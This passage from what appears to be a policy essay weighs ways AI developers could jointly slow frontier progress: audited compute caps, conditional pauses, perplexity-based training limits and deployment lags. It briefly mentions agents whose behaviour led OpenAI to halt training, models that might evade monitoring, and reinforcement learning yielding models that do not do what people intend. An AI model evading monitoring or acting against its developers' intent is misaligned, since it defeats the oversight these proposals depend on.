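The scheme reduces a problem with Anthropic's old pledge, under which a company that declared its own model dangerous might have had to stop alone. If competitors have to stop too, admitting the danger puts the company at less of a disadvantage. A company that was behind might even gain by declaring a danger too readily, because the pause would halt the leader, and this is a good reason to let a shared auditor run the tests. A shared auditor might also ease the antitrust problem, since competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking the law. The purely voluntary version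 looks weakest, because when OpenAI halted training over its agents' behaviour in the autumn of 2026, no competitor is known to have joined it.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes a condition closer to Schelling's. American developers would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, while the government tries to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seems determined to race regardless, the developers would resume, but only as fast as they must to avoid losing. Unlike an unconditional cap, this plan keeps the threat to resume.

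Amodei doubts that the United States could safely wait for a response. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is its AI compute, about nine times China's, rather than a research lead of a few months. If so, the United States could pause and keep most of its advantage as long as it kept its chips. The chips would serve as a reserve, much as long-range missiles did for Nixon and Bush.

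Audited disclosure would make such conditions easier for one company to use. The company could hold capability research to 15% of its compute for six months and promise to renew the cap if named competitors reported audited shares below 25% by a fixed date. Otherwise, it could lift the cap, and its contracts with customers would expire at the same time. Competitors could use published numbers to predict what it would do. But the company would also need its competitors' audits, so the plan could fail if one of them refused to let auditors in.

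### What to cap

A compute cap does not account for better algorithms, which can produce a more capable model with the same compute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests instead measuring the trained model's perplexity, which reflects how well it predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options for the next token, a word or part of a word. Pre-training lowers perplexity, and researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss.

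Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal for "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, although they show competitors its progress.

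The figures suggest a limit could matter soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Crossing the range that Pachocki named would have taken OpenAI 11 months at the earlier rate but would take less than seven weeks at the recent one.

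Two companies cannot directly compare their models' loss per token, because they may divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 80 units. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.64. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to a common limit than they are. Measuring the loss per character would fix this if both companies used the same text.

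Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He shared Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on common measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

First, a limit on loss ignores progress from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, gives some of his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

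Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but might be brilliant at everything else.

Kaplan still worries that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

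Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. In data on 19 models that anyone can download, ability rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best such models overall. If companies like OpenAI follow the same pattern, a perplexity cap would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress by less than that, because the companies would put more effort into the other stages.

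Anthropic has an interest in this dispute, since a crude per-token limit would constrain it sooner than OpenAI. Even so, Kaplan's first objection is hard to answer, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who welcomed the proposal, raised it before Kaplan did. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's pre-training scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A perplexity limit makes more sense alongside a compute cap, which would cover reinforcement learning. The perplexity limit would then catch improvements in pre-training that need no extra chips.

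Lifland warns of another drawback to delaying only training runs. Researchers would keep improving their methods during the delay, so the company could make a sudden leap when training resumed. Anthropic's six-week delay allows some of this because the company's smaller research projects continue. A cap on all capability research would let less unused progress build up.

A developer could also restrict the AI that does its research. One proposal, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, would let companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider a compute cap about as good as such a rule or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because the cap slows research at once while the rule has more lasting benefits. Rivals would understand the nine-month rule more easily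 than a percentage of converted chip-hours, but they would need the same audits to believe a company was following it, since the company could run a newer model on hidden chips.

Kaplan would track three things besides loss: a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These reflect the danger more directly than a count of chips does, but they are harder to measure and easier to dispute. A company that wants rivals to match its restraint might do better to promise a limit on compute, which an auditor can count, and publish the other measurements so that everyone can see whether the limit is working.
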